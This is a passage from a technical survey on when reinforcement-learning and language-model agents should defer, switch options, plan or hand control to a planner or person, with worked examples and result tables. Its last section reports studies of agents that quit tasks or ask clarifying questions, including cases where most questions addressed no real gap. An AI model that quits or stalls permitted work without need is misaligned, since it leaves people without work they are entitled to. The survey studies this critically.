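and each update moves the stopping probability β in the opposite direction to A. If continuing is worth more than choosing afresh, stopping becomes less likely. If it is worth less, stopping becomes more likely.

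Some of the results were easy to interpret. In a gridworld of four connected rooms, the options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were special. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included moving up and the other for those that included moving down.

Yet if the top-level policy always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, o), so A can never be positive. Suppose two options are worth 0.90 and 0.81 in some state. A is −0.09 while the weaker one runs, which raises its stopping probability, and zero while the better one runs, which changes nothing. The update therefore never lowers the stopping probability, and options shrink towards a single step. Bacon and colleagues expected this, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. To counteract it, they added 0.01 to the advantage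 in their Atari experiments.

Options can also collapse in the opposite way, with one taking over the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same stopping objective, which tends to suppress a weaker option before the agent has properly explored it. As *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out, both collapses lead back to standard reinforcement learning. Options that last one step are just actions, and an option that never stops is just a policy. In either case, switches between options don't help locate the key decisions, because the agent switches at every step in the first case and never in the second.

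### Do the learned stopping rules contribute anything?

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, argue that option-critic's rule for when to stop an option does not reliably improve performance. They prove that if the stopping test and the top-level choice of option use the same values, training moves towards a rule that stops the current option at every step. If the top level also explores options that look worse, the rule can block that exploration, and in some problems the resulting loss grows in proportion to the length of training.

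They tested this in the four-rooms gridworld with 350 training runs per setting. One agent learned its stopping rules, and another had to stop after every step. They then froze both agents and averaged the number of steps each took to reach the goal, capped at 1,000.

| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
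| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Adding options helps a great deal, but it helps just as much when every option is limited to one step. Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in the sub-policies. The original settings multiply each learning signal by 250, so a sub-policy can lock onto the first action that looks good in a state and never try another there. In a typical option, this had happened with a wrong action in about three-fifths of states, however many options there were. Adding options reduced the share of states where every option was wrong, from 59 to 4 per cent in one version of the task. When Liu and Jing made the sub-policies explore during training, a single option reached the goal in 36.5 steps.

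When one of these agents changes options in a certain room, the new option may simply be one that had not failed there, so an observer could be wrong to infer that the room calls for a different skill. With eight options to choose from, the top level picked a faulty one in 43 per cent of states even though a sound one was available.

The evidence is strongest for small gridworlds, where Liu and Jing could calculate the right actions exactly. In versions with neural networks and continuous positions, the effect of learned stopping had no consistent direction, although exploration again made one option sufficient. Researchers continue to build on option-critic. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies option-critic's stopping gradient to networks made of many specialised sub-networks.

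### The deliberation cost

The best-known remedy for shrinking options is to charge for ending them. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, call this charge a *deliberation cost*. They assume that running an option requires little thought while choosing a new one is expensive, and train the agent to maximise

J = average over starting points of [Q(s, o) − ηD(s, o)]

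Here Q is the expected discounted task reward, D is the expected discounted total of the costs, and η sets the weight of the costs. The cost of arriving in state s′ with option o running is γβ(s′, o), the discount factor times the probability of stopping. This cost applies even if the agent then picks the same option again.

In the learning rule for β, the charge appears as a margin. The update now follows −(A + η) instead of −A, so stopping becomes more likely only when

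V(s) − Q(s, o) > η

This has the same form as the lazy agent's rule, G(s) > η. The lazy agent compares its best action with the default, while this agent compares a fresh choice with the option already running. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.1 would outweigh the advantage of −0.09, so the agent would learn to stay with the weaker option. The margin prevents needless switching by making the agent tolerate slightly worse options.

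Longer options also spread the charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average charge per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step, about 0.11η when κ is 0.9, and 0.01η for an option that never stops. A large charge can therefore encourage the other collapse, where a single option covers the whole task.

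Harb and colleagues tried charges from 0 to 0.03 on four Atari games. Without a charge, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100 per cent. In *Amidar*, where the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, an agent trained with the charge kept the same option along whole stretches of path and stopped it at certain intersections, which Harb and colleagues call key decision points. The pictures support that reading, but they show selected play from one game, and routes diverge at an intersection whether or not taking the wrong one does any harm.

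Scores also improved, though unevenly. The agents below differ in whether the stopping rule includes only the next charge or later charges as well.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberation cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Next charge only, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Next charge only, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Later charges too, η = 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
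| Later charges too, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| Later charges too, η = 0.03 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

The *Asterix* score fell from 8,700 to 2,450 when η rose from 0.025 to 0.03. Such large changes make it hard to tell which value of η is best, or how much of the difference is due to chance.

Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost a stopgap because it holds the stopping probability down without removing the drift in the original objective. They leave open whether the changed objective can be shown to help. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed η with a learned cost that depends on the state and the option. This removes the need to tune η but makes switches harder to interpret. With a fixed cost, if the agent doesn't switch, a fresh choice was worth at most η more than continuing with the current option. With a learned cost, the reader also needs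 to know its value for that state and option.

### Paying per switch or per step

The lazy-MDP charges for every step of control. The alternative is to charge once each time the agent takes over from the default, and then let it keep control for free. Suppose that two patterns of control earn the same task reward:

| Pattern | Number of takeovers | Number of controlled steps |
|---|---|---|
| One block of ten controlled steps | 1 | 10 |
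| Five isolated controlled steps | 5 | 5 |

With a fee of 0.1, the total charge for the block is 0.1 per run if the fee applies to each switch and 1.0 if it applies to each step. The total for the isolated steps is 0.5 either way. The block therefore has the lower total when the fee is per switch, but the higher total when it is per step. Charging for the return to the default as well would double the number of switches in both rows without changing which total is lower.

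A penalty per step makes it easier to identify the states where a decision matters. It gives a shorter list here, and the benefit of control in each listed state must outweigh that state's own penalty. Under a penalty per switch, the agent may keep control through states where nothing is at stake. If five critical steps have one harmless step between each consecutive pair, an agent penalized per switch can control all nine steps for a single penalty, whereas deferring in the gaps would incur five. Four of its nine control labels would then mark steps where any action would do.

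A penalty for each switch can also give one state two labels. Suppose the agent's own action beats the default by 0.1 in the last state before a run ends, and the penalty for taking over is 0.2. An agent that already has control will keep it, while one that has deferred will not take over. The label depends on both the state and the current controller, so a map of states alone cannot show it.

On the other hand, a penalty per switch labels long sequences of necessary decisions more evenly. In the earlier chain of ten equally necessary choices, a penalty per step makes the agent give up the first choice at a much lower η than the last. If the penalty applies only when the agent takes over, the agent controls the whole chain for any η below about 0.999, so all ten choices get the same label.

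Blocks are also easier to describe. "The agent takes over at the door and keeps control until it has the treasure" describes a behaviour better than a list of thirty squares. The two penalties suit different questions, and an agent could incur both, with one penalty for taking over and a smaller one for each step that follows.

### Repeating an action says little about importance

Some agents choose both an action and how long to keep it up. Jacq and colleagues mention work on dynamic action repetition from 2017 and the skip-MDPs of Biedenkapp and colleagues from 2021, the model behind a method called TempoRL. In a skip-MDP, one policy picks the action and another picks the number of steps to repeat it. If the agent repeats action a for j steps from state s, the value of that choice is

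r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(j−1) r_(j−1) + γ^j V(s_j)

where the r's are the rewards along the way and s_j is the state at the end. This is an option too. Its sub-policy always picks a, and its stopping rule is a time-out after j steps.

A long repetition means that one action stays good enough for a while, but the choice of action can still matter. On the strip, moving right three times from A is worth 0.81, the same as deciding again on each square. An agent that prefers to make fewer decisions will therefore decide only at A and then cross the bridge. The bridge gets no mark, even though it is the only square where a wrong move can kill the robot.

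The reverse error happens at a bend. If a corridor turns upwards at some square, the robot has to change its action there, so the square counts as a decision, even though bumping into the wall once reduces the value by only a tenth with γ = 0.9. As with *TARC*, repetition lengths show how often an agent needs to react, not how well it would do if another policy took over.

In a related 2019 model by Huang and colleagues, the agent controls how often it receives observations and incurs a larger penalty for observing more often. Jacq and colleagues describe this as learning when to observe rather than when to take control. An agent may need to look closely at a situation just to confirm that its current action is still right.

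### Graded deferral

A lazy agent either follows the default or ignores it. A softer approach lets it depart from the default by degrees and charges more for larger departures. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π, d) = sum over actions of π(a | s) × log[π(a | s) / d(a | s)]

It is zero when the agent's policy π matches the default d, and it grows as the agent favours actions that the default would seldom take. In each state the agent maximises

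(average of Q(s, a) under π) − τ × KL(π, d)

where τ sets the price of departing and Q includes the prices the agent expects to pay later. The best policy has a simple formula:

p(a | s) = d(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

with Z(s) chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to give Q(s, a) = τ log[p(a | s)/d(a | s)] + τ log Z(s), and put it into the objective. The objective becomes τ log Z(s) − τ × KL(π, p). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals p.

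The agent therefore starts from the default's probabilities and tilts them towards better actions. A very large τ leaves the default almost unchanged, while a very small one makes the agent pick the best action nearly every time. The three-state example from the discussion of lazy-MDPs, with a random default and τ = 0.5, gives these results:

| State | Chance of going right | KL divergence | Lazy label at η = 0.2 |
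|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | Deferral |
| F | 0.62 | 0.03 | Deferral |
| B | 0.88 | 0.33 | Control |

The chance of going right at F is lower than the 0.75 under the entropy bonus described earlier. With a random default, the two methods differ by a constant amount per step. This difference matters here because going right makes the run longer, which is also why the masking bonus in *RICE* matters.

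### What the divergence measures

The graded labels in the table are more informative than the yes-or-no ones because they show that F matters more than A but much less than B. They also change smoothly with τ, so a small error in a value estimate cannot flip them, as it can flip a yes-or-no label when the lazy-gap is close to η. But they have three weaknesses as measures of importance.

The divergences level off as τ falls. At τ = 0.05, the agent goes right almost every time at both F and B, and the divergence in both states is 0.69, the maximum when the default makes two actions equally likely. The divergence therefore no longer ranks one state above the other.

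The labels from a divergence penalty also depend more on how unusual the agent's action is under the default than on how much it gains. In the earlier cliff example, a lazy agent with η = 0.5 takes control if the default steps off the edge one time in a hundred. An agent with a divergence penalty also avoids the wrong step, but it only has to raise the probability of a safe step from 99 to nearly 100 per cent, which is a divergence of 0.01. Its label for the cliff edge is therefore close to its label for a state where nothing is at stake.

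A default that never takes a certain action causes the opposite problem. The divergence for taking that action is infinite, so the agent can't take it, however large the reward. Hand-written controllers and "repeat the last action" often rule out actions in this way, and someone would have to add a little randomness to them before using them as defaults. A lazy agent, by contrast, can override any default for a penalty of η.

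As with entropy regularisation, someone has to choose a cut-off for what counts as a deferral state, because nearly every state involves some departure from the default. Jacq and colleagues note that penalties of this type often keep the agent close to its own policy from the previous round of training. In that case, a high divergence shows what the last update changed, which may be unrelated to what the task requires.

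InfoBot, a method from 2019 by Goyal and colleagues, uses a more informative default. Its agent receives a goal, such as a target position, and is penalized for diverging from a default policy that receives the state but not the goal. The divergence is high in states where the goal changes what the agent does, and the method treats these states as decision points worth exploring in new tasks. Suppose a corridor leads to a fork and the goal is equally likely to be on either side. In the corridor, the agent makes the same move for either goal, so the divergence is zero. At the fork, the default takes each branch half the time, while an agent that always takes the branch leading to its goal has a divergence of 0.69 nats.

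This meaning is clear but narrow. If every goal lies beyond the bridge, the default learns to cross it too, so the divergence there is zero even though it is the most dangerous square on the map. InfoBot's labels would mark where the agent uses information about its goal, and finding danger would require a different default.

### Are learned hierarchies easier to understand?

A person can in principle learn more from a hierarchy than from a deferral label, because the hierarchy shows what the agent is doing as well as when it decides. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the example of a robot whose joint forces mean little to an observer, but whose skills, "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", are easy to follow. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. Options learned from reward do not come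 with names like the ones in this example.

Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies published up to 2024 and counts 12 that focus on interpretability. Several of these use symbols or natural language to describe the skills or the policy that selects them, and three others have a planner compose the top level from symbolic actions. Much of these policies' readability therefore comes from structure that people supplied.

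*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained four options and describes the abstraction behind them as complex and hard to interpret. To find out how the options helped, it traced how agents used them in a crafting task. The agents usually collected and made things in the same order, from stone to a finished hammer. One option appeared more towards the end of the sequence, but so did ordinary single actions, and sometimes two options served the same stage. A person can learn something from such traces, but each set of options needs its own investigation.

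In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new method's options produce similar behaviour when they lie close together in the agent's internal space. Among the methods it is compared with, HIQL also represents options from different groups of behaviour as similar, while OPAL represents options within the same group as dissimilar. The new method's options changed gradually in use, with consecutive choices only 25 to 30 per cent as far apart as two random ones. This makes the options easier to group, but a person still has to work out what each group does. The gradual change also leaves few sharp switches to mark as decisions.

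Another approach makes the goal of each option visible. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) presents a method that detects sudden novelty while the agent explores, traces it to a few features of the image, and trains an option to bring those features about. A box drawn on the screen can then show a viewer which part of the image counts as success, but it doesn't explain how the option's sub-policy gets there.

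*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt at a readable hierarchy. It argues that skills learned without guidance often overlap or collapse. Rather than discovering skills from reward, its system, NEXUS, uses a language model to read the game's manual and write a reward function for each skill and a set of rules for choosing between skills, which a person then checks. In *Seaquest*, the rules are to surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, otherwise to fight if an enemy is close, otherwise to rescue a diver if one is available, and otherwise to fight.

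| Rule-based agent for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE, which picks single actions | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, which picks skills | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The comparison is a little unfair to NUDGE, whose rules account for each action. NEXUS leaves the actions to neural networks, so the count misses part of its complexity. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that the rules explain why a skill is running and the reward function explains what it is meant to achieve, but nothing explains how the skill achieves it.

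NEXUS uses readable rules for the larger choices and neural networks for the details of carrying them out. A lazy agent with a hand-written default instead uses readable rules in the states where it defers and a neural network where those rules fall short.

Across six training runs, NEXUS agents matched the scores of ordinary agents in most cases and made more progress towards the aims in the manuals. In *Seaquest*, ordinary agents mostly shot enemies, which earns points, whereas NEXUS agents also rescued divers. When Emunds and colleagues removed the enemies, the agents with written rules did better because the rules triggered the fighting skill less often. These agents had an advantage over most others because they received the positions of objects directly instead of having to find them in the image.

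NEXUS chooses a skill at every step and has no learned stopping rule, so its readability does not depend on how long a skill lasts. This fits Liu and Jing's finding that learned durations did not account for option-critic's success. In a more flexible version, several rules can apply at once and learned values determine the final choice, so a person can see which skills were allowed but not fully why one was chosen. Emunds and colleagues measured readability by counting rules and checks, and left a study with human readers to future work.

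## Handing over to a planner or a person

In most of the systems described so far, the default is simpler or worse than the agent. An agent can also pass a decision to something more capable, such as a search program that looks several moves ahead or a person who knows the task. This help takes time, money or attention, so a handover usually means that the agent has low confidence in its choice or that the step is hard for it, not that the choice hardly matters.

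### Stakes and confidence

A robot at a fork in a path shows how the two kinds of label can differ. One branch leads to the goal, for a reward of 1, and the other leads into the water, for a reward of −1. A sign points to the safe branch. The robot reads a clean sign correctly 99 per cent of the time and a faded one 70 per cent of the time, and it can only guess when the sign is blank. Other forks have the same kinds of sign but are harmless, with rewards of 0.05 and −0.05.

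Two robots face these forks. One is a lazy agent with a random default and a control penalty η of 0.1. The other can call a person, who picks the right branch 95 per cent of the time, with a penalty of 0.2 per call. At a dangerous fork, a call has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.70.

| Rewards at the fork | Sign | Expected reward from the robot's own choice | Lazy label | Call to a person |
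|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | Clean | 0.98 | Control | No |
| 1 or −1 | Faded | 0.40 | Control | Yes |
| 1 or −1 | Blank | 0 | Deferral | Yes |
| 0.05 or −0.05 | Clean | 0.049 | Deferral | No |
| 0.05 or −0.05 | Faded | 0.02 | Deferral | No |

A random move earns 0 on average and the run ends after the choice, so the third column is also the lazy-gap.

At a dangerous fork with a clean sign, both agents choose for themselves. When the sign is faded, the lazy agent still chooses, because reading the sign correctly 70 per cent of the time is much better than a coin toss. The other agent hands the decision to a person, who reads the faded sign more accurately.

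Lazy labels don't show how dangerous a fork is. At the fork with the blank sign, the robot's guess is no better than a random move, so the lazy agent defers, and the deadliest fork on the map gets the same label as the harmless ones. The robot's calls don't reliably show danger either, because it makes no call at a dangerous fork that it can handle. A rule based only on confidence, such as "call below 80 per cent", would also make the robot call at the harmless fork with the faded sign.

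All this assumes the robot's percentages are right. If it assigns a high probability to a wrong reading of an unfamiliar sign, it won't call for help, however dangerous the fork is.

### A planner that costs time

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) study an agent that can either react at once or stop to plan. Its *reactive policy* consists of four neural networks that learned to imitate a planner on half of the tasks. The planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, and an exact model of the environment. It can search ahead 15, 30 or 50 per cent of the task's length. A *meta-policy*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses between the reactive policy and the planner.

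Every move takes one unit of time, and planning k moves ahead takes a further αk units, so the reward for a plan is −k − αk. With the usual setting of α = 0.5, a ten-move plan takes 15 units, so planning is better if the reactive policy would need more than 15 moves to get equally far. A choice to react therefore means only that the reactive policy is good enough at this value of α. The agent also carries out each plan to the end before it chooses again, so the states along the way get no label.

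Labiosa and Hanna do not show the meta-policy the state itself, because it would then be as lost in unfamiliar states as the reactive policy. It receives an uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with a short history of these values. For continuous actions, the score is the variance among the actions that the four networks propose. For a list of actions, the agent averages the networks' probabilities to get p̄(a) and calculates the entropy:

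u(s) = −(sum over actions of p̄(a) × log p̄(a))

This second score can be high either because the networks have not learned which move to make or because the choice makes no difference. If two networks are certain of "left" and two are certain of "right", the average gives each move a probability of one half, and the score is 0.69. The score is also 0.69 if all four networks give each move a probability of one half because both moves are equally good.

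### Results in five environments

In *Box Push*, the agent pushes three boxes onto their targets, and a wrong push can make the task impossible. In *DoorKey*, it fetches a key, opens a door and walks to the goal. In *Fetch*, a robot arm must avoid obstacles. *Maze* is a gridworld, and *Navigation* allows continuous movement. Half of the tasks in each environment were unfamiliar to the reactive policy. The table shows average returns over 30 training runs, where a return closer to zero means a faster finish.

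| Environment | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Choices that went to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 56% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 76% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 23% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 49% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 80% |

The learned choice beat every fixed strategy, by a wide margin in *Box Push* and *Fetch* and narrowly in *DoorKey* and *Navigation*. The last column counts choices rather than moves, so it overstates the reactive policy's share of the moves. If each plan in *Box Push* lasted ten moves, the reactive policy would account for 44 per cent of the choices but only about 7 per cent of the moves.

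Having an exact model also gives the planner an advantage. Labiosa and Hanna acknowledge that no such model is available in most real settings, and a planner with a faulty one could be wrong in the same unfamiliar states where the reactive policy needs help.

### What triggers the planner

To find out what the meta-policy relies on, Labiosa and Hanna retrained it with one piece of information removed at a time. *Box Push* dominates their overall averages, so the table shows it separately from the other environments.

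| Information removed | Box Push | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| None | −24.3 | −24.1 |
| Uncertainty score | −73.9 | −27.6 |
| History | −110.7 | −26.8 |
| Previous choice | −36.3 | −24.6 |
| Distance to the goal | −20.9 | −26.9 |

The history mattered more than the uncertainty score in *Box Push* and about as much elsewhere. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that without the history, the agent can't tell whether it is making progress. The agent may therefore call the planner after a rise in uncertainty, or after several decisions that brought it no closer to the goal. An observer needs a log of both the history and the uncertainty score to tell which.

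The number of calls also depends on things other than the agent's competence. As the planning cost α rose from 0.1 to 5, the agent reacted more often, including in states where it reacted badly. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little random noise to the actions, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45 to 70 per cent, and the share of long plans fell from about 20 to 5 per cent. The noise made long plans less reliable, because errors accumulate when the agent can't replan on the way, but it didn't improve the reactive policy.

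In a further experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's moves. Its uncertainty fell in all three environments, and the meta-policy eventually chose it every time. A map made at that point would have shown no handovers, though a wrong push in *Box Push* was as fatal as before. With a random default, skill has the opposite effect on the labels, since an agent that has learned to cross a bridge has more reason to take control there. Maps saved at several points in training would be more useful, because they would show which situations the agent mastered and when. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the meta-policy would notice a reactive policy that was getting worse.

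### Language-model agents that decide when to plan

Agents built on large language models face a similar choice, since they can answer at once or first write out some reasoning, which takes time and computing power. In *All Language Models Large and Small* (2024), a separate switcher learns in which states to call a larger model. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, instead train one model to decide at each step whether to write a new plan or continue with the old one. In principle, it should write one when

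average of [V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > cost of planning

where V is the expected future reward. The cost includes the text itself, any delay, and the harm from changing course too often. The agent never calculates these quantities. It learns from the task reward minus a charge for the length of each plan. The rule resembles the deliberation cost for options, because continuing is free and a fresh choice has to earn its price.

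Paglieri and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, plan at fixed intervals in a graph-search task and in *Crafter*, a survival game. It did best at intermediate intervals. When it planned at every step of the graph search, it doubled back more than at any other setting. Asking the model to plan "only when necessary" was unreliable because it often planned at every step or not at all.

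They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 games in which the larger one had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and continued with reinforcement learning. The small model scored 0.387 in *Crafter*, compared with 0.379 for the large one, and wrote 85 per cent less text. The large model had no training on the game, so this comparison shows the effect of training and doesn't isolate the value of well-timed plans. The planning agent clearly beat a small model that had the same two stages of training but never saw or wrote plans, which is a better comparison.

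When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning, the agent wrote fewer plans without losing much reward. They suggest that it had absorbed some of the planning into its network. If so, a step without a plan isn't necessarily an easy step. But a written plan gives an observer more information than a label does, and a person can replace it. With plans from a person, the agent collected diamonds, which it never did alone.

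Later systems vary the amount of thought in other ways:

- In *ARES* (2026), a small router picks low, medium or high reasoning effort for each step. It learns from examples of the lowest effort that completed a step, and it saves up to 52.7 per cent of the reasoning text with little loss of success. "High" here is a prediction that less effort would fail, and it does not measure how much harm a failure would do.
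- *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) presents an agent that learns to choose among several depths of thought, with a training method that uses the agent's confidence to assign credit to individual steps.
- *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned everything at the start and replanned only on demand were as accurate as agents that planned step by step.
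- In *Continue or Replan?* (2026), a robot's model proposes a sequence of actions, and a small added network decides after each one whether to continue. Average success over 50 simulated tasks rose from 89.88 to 93.94 per cent. On two tasks with a real robot it rose from 74 to 92 per cent and from 44 to 84 per cent.

Planning less often can make an agent perform worse. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that pushes a block completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. In a task like this, the best agent replans at every step, so an observer can't tell from the timing of its plans which steps are hard.

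### Giving control to a person

With a person as the stand-in, the cost of a handover includes the effort of taking over. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add up three costs at every step:

total cost = sum over steps of (cost of what happens + cost of whoever is in control + cost of any switch)

They tested this on a simulated three-lane road, where the penalty was 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine had learned to drive on empty roads. The simulated human driver judged the danger ahead with some random error but coped better with traffic. The system learned to let the machine drive when traffic was low and to switch to the human when it increased.

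The traffic level on this road seldom changes from one row to the next, so the benefit of a handover depends partly on the rows still to come. Suppose that in heavy traffic the human saves 0.3 per row, but there is a penalty of 0.1 for each row the human drives and a penalty of 1 for switching. With n rows left, a handover gains 0.2n − 1, which is positive only if more than five rows remain. The same traffic would therefore lead to a handover near the start of a ten-row trip but not near the end.

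Joshi and colleagues tested whether early handovers improve results. Their method compares handing over now with waiting at least one more step. In their synthetic task, state 6 has a reward of −5 and every other state has a reward of 1. The learned policy chooses poorly in states 2, 3 and 4, which makes state 6 more likely. Their method handed over in those three states, while the reward was still 1. A version that considered only the immediate reward waited until state 6.

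They also used a diabetes simulator and the records of people with HIV:

| Task | Learned policy alone | Expert policy alone | With handovers | Steps handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, second-line therapy | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, subtype M | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination did better than either policy alone, although its lead over the expert policy in the first HIV study is within the margin of error. No clinician took over from the system in any of these tests. The "clinician" in the diabetes task was a policy trained with Q-learning, so the results don't include the delays and mistakes that a real handover could cause.

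Joshi and colleagues also try to tell the clinician something about the uncertainty behind a handover. Using the plausible patient models that their method draws, they split the variance of the final outcome into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages

The variance within each model comes from chance in the patient's response, which more data cannot reduce. The variance between models comes from gaps in the data. At the first handover in a sample run, these gaps accounted for only about 1 per cent of the total variance in both the synthetic and the diabetes task. But the calculation assumes that the clinician has already taken over, so it describes how uncertain the outcome is after the handover and does not explain why the learned policy was the worse choice.

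### Advice that a person may ignore

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, reverse the roles, so that a person makes every move and the machine either advises or stays silent. When the machine is silent, the person acts as usual, so Chen and colleagues compare silence with the lazy action. They subtract a penalty, β, for each piece of advice, just as a lazy-MDP subtracts η each time the agent takes control.

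The machine's control is weaker than a lazy agent's, however, because the person follows the advice only with probability θ, the *adherence level*. Otherwise the person picks one of the other actions, in the usual proportions. Let h be the chance that the person would have taken the advised action anyway. Advice changes that chance from h to θ, so it is worth giving when

(θ − h) × (value of the advised action − average value of the person's other actions) > β

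Suppose a novice who moves at random is steering the robot on the bridge. Moving right is worth 1.00, the other three moves are worth −0.40 on average, and h is 0.25. If the novice follows advice 90 per cent of the time, advising them to go right gains 0.91. If they follow it 40 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.21. With β = 0.3, the machine gives advice in the first case but not in the second, though the square is equally dangerous in both. When the machine gives no advice, it can therefore mean either that the person is managing well or that they are unlikely to follow advice.

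Chen and colleagues prove that wherever the machine gives advice, the best possible advice from then on is worth at least β more than permanent silence. This follows because advising must do at least as well as never speaking again even after penalties are subtracted, and speaking now already incurs a penalty of β. But the difference is between two whole futures, so most of it may come from advice at later steps.

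They illustrate the method with a version of *Flappy Bird*, where a bird collects stars and avoids walls. The map has a stretch of stars, a stretch of walls and a stretch with both. With β = 0.3, a simulated player who chased stars got advice from the machine almost only in the stretches with walls, while a cautious player, who concentrated on avoiding walls, got it almost only in the stretches with stars. The places where the machine gave advice therefore reflect each player's weaknesses as much as the map.

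The same work describes a more efficient way to sweep the penalty β. The algorithm explores the task once and then calculates near-optimal advice for every β, or for a budget such as "no more than five pieces of advice". The guarantee applies only to tasks with a limited number of states, so Atari games would still require repeated training.

Good moves can also make bad advice. In an example from Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, going left earns 0.5, while going right leads to a second choice worth 1 or −1. A user alone goes left, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. An assistant suggests the best move both times, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability p. The average reward is then

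(1 − p)/2 + p²

This is 0.74 when p is 0.8 but 0.44 when p is 0.25, which is worse than no help because the assistant has led the user to a place where ignoring one suggestion does serious harm. Below p = 0.5, the assistant should recommend the safe left turn.

Dieckow and Murena also simulated users whose willingness to accept suggestions declined. With these users, an assistant that could stay silent kept its suggestions for critical states. If each suggestion uses up some of a user's patience, the assistant may stay silent in a state that matters to save its influence for one that matters more.

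### Agents that stop or ask for help

An agent can also end the task. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 language models an option to quit and tested them on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions left out something important, for example which of several people should get access to a house. One prompt only mentioned the option to quit, while another told the agent that it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. One of the 12 models, Qwen 3 32B, also scored every agent's safety from 0 to 3.

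| Model | Quit rate, option only | Quit rate, told when to quit | Safety, no option | Safety, told when to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Across the 12 models, the detailed instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Giving the agents only the option to quit raised safety by 0.17, a smaller gain that Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". Every task was designed to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would quit a clear and harmless task.

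The quit rates are hard to interpret as a measure of doubt. Claude 4 Sonnet quit more than twice as often under the stricter prompt, even though the tasks were the same. GPT-5 seldom quit, but it was safer than most of the other models even without the option to quit.

An agent that asks a question can continue the task, but agents often ask the wrong question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on programming and database tasks with missing information. GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.0 to 1.5 questions per task, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 to 4.7. Only 40 per cent of Opus's questions addressed a real gap (precision), and it asked about 49 per cent of the gaps (recall). Whether such an agent asks a question is therefore weak evidence of whether information is missing.

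The result of a request for help depends on how the agent asks and who answers. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, trained a policy for consulting an expert during *Minecraft* tasks. The policy increased success by 32 per cent on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70 per cent on very difficult ones. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people acted on requests for help written by language models. In an object-retrieval task, experts succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and novices 41.4 per cent, because the requests often left out what a novice needed to know. A failure after a handover may therefore result from a poorly written request.

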